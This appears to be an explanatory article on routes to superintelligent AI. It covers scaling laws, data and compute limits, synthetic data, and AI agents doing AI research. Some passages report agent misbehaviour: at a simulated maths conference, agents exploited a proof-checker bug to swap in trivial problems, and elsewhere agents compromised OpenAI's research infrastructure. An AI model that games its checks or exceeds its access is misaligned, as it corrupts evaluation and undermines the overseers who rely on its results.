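# Proposed routes to superintelligent AI and the technical barriers each one faces

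## What superintelligence means and how far along each proposed route is

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually artificial, that outperforms humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Programs that beat all humans at a single task have existed for decades. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any biologist. Neither is a superintelligence, because neither can do much else. Researchers and philosophers have proposed many routes to superintelligence. One is to build on today's general-purpose AI. Companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into the infrastructure for that AI, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. Some other routes need scientific knowledge that nobody has yet, and a few exist only as equations or as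 speculation about exotic physics.

### Two thresholds

Discussions of the subject usually set a lower threshold, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a higher one, superintelligence. An AGI can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human. The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online discussion series on the book, quotes his definition as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The definition doesn't specify how many humans the system has to outperform. An AI that far outdid any single person in every field would seem to qualify, even if a company of ten thousand people could still outdo it.

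*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues that first appeared in June 2026, sets a higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and let it do the work, and then no machine could ever count as better than humans. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, falls between the two definitions, though the researchers concede that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

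The definition matters most for routes that rely on many minds working together. Research fields and large companies already do things that no individual could. Bostrom used a separate term, collective superintelligence, for the extreme case. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes it as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system. Under the DeepMind definition, a million copies of one AI can count as a single system, but that system has to beat the best that organised humans can do.

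Today's AI meets neither definition of superintelligence, though its abilities are very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, described wide agreement among experts that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. That assessment was soon out of date, and the current version of the report by Genewein and colleagues cites an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues still place AGI in the future. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough, with weaknesses in lasting learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

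### How a language model works

The leading systems are language models with additional components. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula has many layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to the parts of the input most relevant to the word being processed.

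In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect text from across the internet and cut it into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A network that encodes some chemistry predicts chemistry textbooks better, so training shifts the weights towards encoding chemistry without anyone programming it in.

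The resulting base model only continues text, so developers make it useful through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human judgements, or from a program that runs code against tests or compares a result with a known answer. A program can score millions of attempts cheaply, but only on tasks whose results it can check, called verifiable tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of computing power.

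A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, however much people use it. Its performance can still improve if it does more computation on each question. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and some systems generate many candidate answers and select one. Genewein and colleagues judge that the returns from this extra computation flatten fairly soon with today's models.

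Developers connect the model to software, often called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory store, a web browser or a computer for running code. The model issues a command, receives the result as new text, and continues from there. A system that pursues a task over many such steps is called an agent.

### What no program can compute

All of this runs on ordinary digital computers, and mathematicians have known the outer limit of such machines since the 1930s. A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. It is computable if some finite program produces the right output for every input and then stops, no matter how much time or memory it needs. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could in principle search every possible game, even though no realistic computer would ever finish.

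Other functions cannot be computed however long the computer runs. Alan Turing's 1936 work led to the standard example, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

No cleverer method works in every case. To see why, suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D uses H to find out whether P would stop when run on its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about D. This contradicts the assumption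 that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

The proof rules out a single program that correctly settles the halting question for every program, but programs can still settle it for a great many others. Genewein and colleagues count the halting problem among the limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. Applying the proof to physical machines requires assuming that a Turing machine (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) could simulate any physical process with finite resources. Most researchers accept this assumption, but the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no program can reproduce.

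### Two lists of routes

Bostrom named five routes in 2014: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a human brain), biological enhancement of human cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought that having several routes made superintelligence more likely to arrive eventually. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group instalment, he expected enough incremental progress to deliver both emulation and biological enhancement (for example, through repeated rounds of embryo selection). He doubted that brain implants would lead to superintelligence, because surgery carries health risks, the eyes and ears are already hard to improve on as channels into the brain, and the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere.

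The first entry on Bostrom's list, "artificial intelligence", looks too broad in 2026. It covers hand-written algorithms, simulated evolution, brain-inspired designs, and a "seed AI" that improves its own architecture. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom distinguished between brain-inspired AI, a mathematical approach from first principles, and brute computational force. He preferred the mathematical approach because it would push programmers to understand what they were building. Neither list includes the approach that came to dominate, training ever larger networks to predict text, as a separate route.

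The DeepMind researchers divide what Bostrom lumped together into four pathways: scaling up computing power, models and data; shifting to new kinds of algorithm; forming groups of AI agents that are collectively more capable than their members; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round. Only scaling has a historical record from which to forecast. The researchers expect progress on several pathways at once, with gains on one feeding the others.

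Their list starts from AGI and covers AI development from there, so it has no separate entries for brain emulation, enhanced humans or brain implants. This is a large omission if AGI turns out to be hard, because emulation was meant to reach human-level intelligence without first understanding how intelligence works. Neither list includes machines that would exceed Turing's limit.

Four labels help to keep such different proposals apart:

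- Pursued at scale: large organisations are spending heavily on the route. Scaling up language models is the obvious example.
- Partly demonstrated: some component works, or the whole works in miniature, but nobody has shown that it extends to superintelligence. Brain emulation belongs here. Researchers have mapped how all the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, which is a long way from a working copy of a human brain.
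- Formal ideal: a design with an exact mathematical definition that nobody can run as defined, or not on any realistic computer. AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal on average across all computable environments, is the standard case.
- Thought experiment: the route depends on something that may not be physically possible, such as a computer that sends its results back in time.

The labels describe what people have done so far. A route with a vast budget can still stall.

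### Kinds of barrier

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence. One is a deliberate political slowdown after accidents or a public backlash. The technical obstacles facing the various routes involve physical constraints, computation, data, evaluation or missing scientific knowledge, and they need quite different remedies.

Physics sets absolute limits on how fast signals travel, how much information fits in a given space and how little energy a computation can use. Chip-making capacity, power supply and the speed at which data moves between processors are more immediate constraints. Experiments also take time. An AI might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but testing them would still depend on how quickly cells and patients respond.

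Computational barriers can be absolute or only a matter of how much computing power is available. AIXI relies on an incomputable function, which no amount of computing power can evaluate. Rerunning evolution on a computer is possible in principle, but Bostrom's rough calculation in 2014 put the computation it needs out of reach for a century unless someone found a more efficient method. Problems that take too much computation to solve exactly can often be approximated well enough. Chess programs, for example, beat every human while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Nobody has a general way to tell in advance which problems allow such approximations.

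Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade. Data can also be the wrong kind. For example, a record of other people's decisions does not always contain what a learner needs to act well, because it omits what the learner's own actions would have caused. AI-generated text might fill part of the gap, but naively training a model on its own output repeatedly can make it worse.

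Evaluation is a less obvious difficulty. Training and automated search both need a score to improve against, and human experts become less useful as judges once a system surpasses them. A flawed score is worse than none, because a strong optimiser will exploit the flaw. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

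Missing scientific knowledge is the hardest barrier to measure. For brain emulation, nobody knows how much detail a copy needs. Connections and simple models of neurons might be enough, but the physicist Richard Jones has argued that a simulation would have to go down to molecules, which he considers infeasible. For language models, one of the DeepMind researchers, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed an "abstraction barrier": systems trained on human concepts may recombine them brilliantly but be unable to form new ones. He and his co-authors think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. This is an intuition that nobody could test as they describe it, because too little pre-Newtonian science was written to match the amount of text a modern model receives. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the question,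 since a system can prove a new theorem with concepts that humans already had.

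## Scaling up today's models

The best-funded route to superintelligence is to keep enlarging existing systems. Its supporters think the methods behind today's language models are good enough to reach human level and then surpass it, given more computing power, more data and larger models. Large companies are pursuing this route, and developers can use a formula to predict roughly how much the next increase in size will improve a model.

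### The scaling law

The formula predicts a model's loss, which is the penalty −log *p* averaged over all the tokens in a text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion weights, and fitted one equation to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

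The original constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the equation to 240 data points recovered from a published graph and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Training on 20 tokens per weight gives roughly the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of computation. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is then 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or 0.0815, and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Making both the model and the data ten times larger shrinks the size term by a factor of 10^0.3478, about 2.23, to 0.0366, and the data term by a factor of 2.32, to 0.0324. The loss falls to 1.8862, a drop of 0.088, or 4.4%.

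Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. The typical (geometric mean) probability it assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, which corresponds to a drop in loss of 0.088. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.039. The original constants would have predicted a drop of 0.115 for the first step, so modest errors in the fit matter a good deal when extrapolating. The fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

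### From loss to ability

A 4% drop in loss is small for a hundredfold increase in computation, but loss is a poor measure of what a model can do. It is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine, so the few that determine whether a proof or program is correct barely affect it.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can also produce large improvements on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A smooth improvement can therefore look like a sudden new ability on a pass-or-fail test. Genewein and colleagues cite analyses that attribute at least some apparent jumps to the choice of measure.

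Models can also improve in ways the formula leaves out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after reasoning models, which are trained with more reinforcement learning and use more computation per question. On three of four measures, reasoning models improved two to three times faster than earlier models. Those three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

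### Tenfold growth a year

The case for reaching superintelligence by scaling rests on several trends that multiply one another. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5× a year, spending on hardware about 2.5×, and algorithmic efficiency about 3×. Together, these would increase effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, 11.25× a year, which they round down to 10×. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billion-fold in ten.

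Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, supports the hardware figure. It reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023.

The spending figure now looks high for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Part of that growth comes from better chips, and dividing by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves spending growth of about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a matching rise of roughly 70% a year in capital spending at the largest cloud companies. The leading developers are growing faster than the industry. The computation used to train top language models has risen 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on computing is rising 4× a year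 at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers estimate it from how much less computation newer models need to reach the same level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3× a year from the falling price of a fixed benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only open models to limit the effect of competition. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based on how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls.

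With the newer figures for hardware and spending, effective compute grows about 7.6× a year if the algorithmic gain is 3×, and about 25× if it is 10×. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for the algorithmic gain give 5× and 127×. DeepMind's tenfold figure is a reasonable round number within this very wide range.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older kind of network, in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore come from a few old inventions that yield larger gains as training runs grow. If so, a slowdown in spending would slow two of the factors at once.

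### The supply of human text

Under the formula, data must grow along with model size, but the internet is finite. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion plausible. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Models with the best balance of size and data would reach the limit in about 2028. Developers often train smaller models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run, and doing this by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027. Papers from 2026 still rely on this estimate.

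In 2022 some of the same researchers had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock because carefully filtered web pages proved about as good for training as books and scientific papers, and because models can be trained on the same text several times. The gains from repetition fade after about four passes, according to *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026).

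Running out of new training data would not stop progress immediately. If D stays at 300 trillion tokens, the data term in the worked example's formula remains at about 0.011 however large the model becomes, but the size term can still shrink. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that larger models alone could provide gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off.

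### Training on text that models write

Developers can also have models write new training text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning against this. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. When they kept none of the original data, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better) rose from 20 to 28. They call this degradation model collapse.

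Models trained on earlier models' output lose information partly because of sampling. Suppose an unusual fact appears once in a million sentences and a model writes only 100,000. The fact will probably be missing from the new dataset, in which case the next model can't learn it. Rare material disappears first, and over many generations the output becomes more uniform.

The experiment is a poor guide to what a careful developer would do, because developers can keep the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the degradation was minor. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic text was added to the real data instead of replacing it.

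Filtering can help too. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but when an outside checker rejected poor samples, they became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the paper also proves, for a much simpler model, that repeated retraining pulls the model towards whatever the checker treats as correct, so the early gains level off or even reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. A program that checks mathematical proofs comes close to that standard, but no comparable checker exists for history or business strategy.

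Some of the strongest evidence for synthetic text comes from rewriting, where a model turns an existing document into, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started with only 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a model on it, had that model rewrite the text, and trained another model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. The second model beat the best one trained on the original text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights.

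In a larger experiment with plentiful web text, Roberts and colleagues used a separate model to do the rewriting. Prediction of general web text was best when rewritten text made up 32% of the training data. The resulting model outperformed the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation. It was still slightly worse on average, mostly because it did worse on code. In some areas, then, a model can surpass the one that rewrote its training text, but this training run used only about a sixtieth of the computation of the 70-billion-weight model in the worked example. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the leading models.

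Models can also use extra computation to search for better answers than they would normally give, and developers can train the next model on those answers. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. They expect the data shortage to do no more than slow progress, provided that such methods and learning from interaction keep scaling with computing power.

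### Chips, power and connections

Using synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text requires more computation, and therefore more hardware and electricity. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

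The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough to power roughly a million American homes. Companies can build one of that size in about two years, so the main difficulty is to keep multiplying the number of sites. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass 450 gigawatts by the end of 2030. All the world's AI computing currently draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

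Developers have also scaled up by making training runs longer, but this growth is coming to an end. Training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and longer runs account for around a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Training runs for leading models should reach that limit around 2027.

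Adding chips does not always yield proportionally more useful work. A chip can only multiply numbers once they arrive from its memory, and the speed of that transfer, called memory bandwidth, is limited. If a model has 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, and uses all of them, its chips must read 700 gigabytes from memory for every step of text they generate. Serving many users at once helps, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each user. During training, thousands of chips must also exchange intermediate results, and the slowest link can hold up the rest. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could become the dominant cost as models grow, unless engineers design better memory and connections.

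So far, engineers have kept ahead of this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

### Money

Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June 2026, such spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, which would make them rely more on savings, borrowing or investors.

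Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, it has agreed to pay the AI developer xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic can afford this because its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

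Demand for model output is growing about 10× a year, against 3–4× for supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, growth of 4× a year would require worldwide spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If growth in computing power slowed, developers would still have more chips each year, and the chips would continue to improve.

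### Is quantity enough?

Few researchers argue that scaling up pretraining alone would lead to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues reject the idea and say that many others do too. The serious disagreement is about whether scaling would be enough if it also included reinforcement learning, extra computation per question and tools.

One argument for scaling draws on Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. More computing power allows more search, so it should produce more intelligence. But blind search fails on almost any realistic problem, even chess. Progress therefore also requires better search methods, which computing power alone doesn't guarantee.

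Another argument is that developers could reach superintelligence by copying a human-level system rather than making it smarter. With enough hardware, they could run a billion copies, each thinking many times faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that the result would be a superintelligence.

Thirty thousand experts working for ten years, roughly DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, would do 300,000 years of work. A billion copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do as much in about sixteen minutes. Sequential work can't be divided this way, but if thinking were the only constraint, the copies would still finish ten years of successive steps in one year.

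The argument has a gap between "human level" and "expert". AGI under DeepMind's definition only has to match a median human, and a billion median humans might never produce a proof that requires an exceptional mathematician. Copies of the same model also share its blind spots, so a billion of them could make the same mistake. The argument is much stronger if each copy is as good as the best specialists in every field, but then most of the progress toward superintelligence has to happen before the copying starts. The result also depends on how well the copies cooperate.

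The central question for Genewein and colleagues is whether scaling can last long enough. The copies argument could hold even if spending stopped growing. They estimate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. A budget that paid for a thousand human-level copies at the start of the decade would pay for a billion at the end. This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at its recent pace without ever-larger training runs, which is untested.

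## AI systems that carry out AI research

DeepMind's researchers estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding those algorithms. If AI systems took over this work, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress would depend less on how many skilled researchers a company can hire. At the large companies pursuing this route, AI agents already write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but no company has shown an AI that can develop its own successor without human direction.

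### Who does what in the research cycle

An improvement to a language model usually starts with an idea, such as a new way to score answers during reinforcement learning. A researcher writes the code, tries the change on small models, and uses the results to work out whether it helped and why. If the change still seems to help in larger models, someone has to decide whether to include it in a full training run, which ties up expensive hardware for weeks or months. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, as OpenAI noted in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use agents.

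Agents have progressed furthest in the coding part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase by May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

AI systems are also good at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The comparison with people and earlier models is fair, but the size of the gain depends on how much room for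 improvement the starting code leaves, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up 52-fold.

Agents now do some of the analysis too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little background and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the two or three days it would normally take.

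AI agents can come up with research ideas, at least within a problem that people have chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers was closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 in computing costs, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

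People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning.

Anthropic distinguishes two possible futures for AI development. In the first, which the company thinks it is probably heading toward, AI does most of the development work while people choose the directions and judge the results. Progress could be very fast, but a shortage of human attention or good human judgement could slow it. In the second, which Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their successors, and people would mostly check and oversee the work. The pace would depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

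### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI reports that it met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, by which it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would also work under human supervision, so meeting the target would not by itself result in AI systems that improve AI without human involvement.

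By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below the human total. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users had daily bills of as much as $23,000.

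These figures measure effort. Eight hours of agent time might replace a week of human work, or it might produce code that gets thrown away. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the agents. A drop in requests for help may be better evidence. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions.

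In November, OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

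Success rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are still low for an agent working alone. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and each had a 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and that it never goes back to repair one. Well-timed human help greatly improves these odds. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The agents are therefore much more useful to an experienced researcher, and further from replacing one, than their unassisted success rates suggest.

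Agents that work inside a company's research systems can also damage them. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure environments because of their possible hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. About 85% of the lost computing power went to other models, so the restriction slowed work on Astra-class models much more than it slowed research as a whole.

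### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. He wanted to know the researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total useful output. The estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. His simplest model treats research as the product of two kinds of work:

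research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Kwa sets β, the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, at one half. If the amount of code grows eightfold and their other work, which includes thinking, writing and discussing results, stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula makes an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, so Kwa tried a more general version with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher σ is, the more easily code and other work can replace each other. When it is low, more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. For each value of σ, he calculated how much AI must have sped up an hour of coding to produce eight times as much code.

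| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1.0 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2.0 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3.0 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they can have written eight times as much code only if AI made each remaining hour of coding enormously productive. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The two effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the real figure happened to be close.

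The model also rules out an absolute bottleneck. If research could go no faster than the other work, and that work used to take half the time, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. Engineers produced eight times as much code, so either extra code has some value without extra thinking, or they are writing code they don't need.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. People at METR use AI to write plenty of software that they would not have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers allowed to use AI wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, near the middle of that range, leaves a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, this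 corresponds to an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's central estimate, taking all of this into account, is about 2.5.

Anthropic's own staff gave a higher estimate in March 2026, when the median answer among 130 employees on its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which he considered very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the answers. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had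 made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have, and they used much weaker models.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a company's overall progress speeds up by less than its researchers do. Greenblatt has suggested that progress is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays fixed and researchers become 2.5 times as productive, which is Kwa's central estimate, research would move 1.66 times as fast. Researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research.

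### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates guess at the result from an input, such as code. METR examined the results directly for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team studied the company for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. It examined internal benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

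METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

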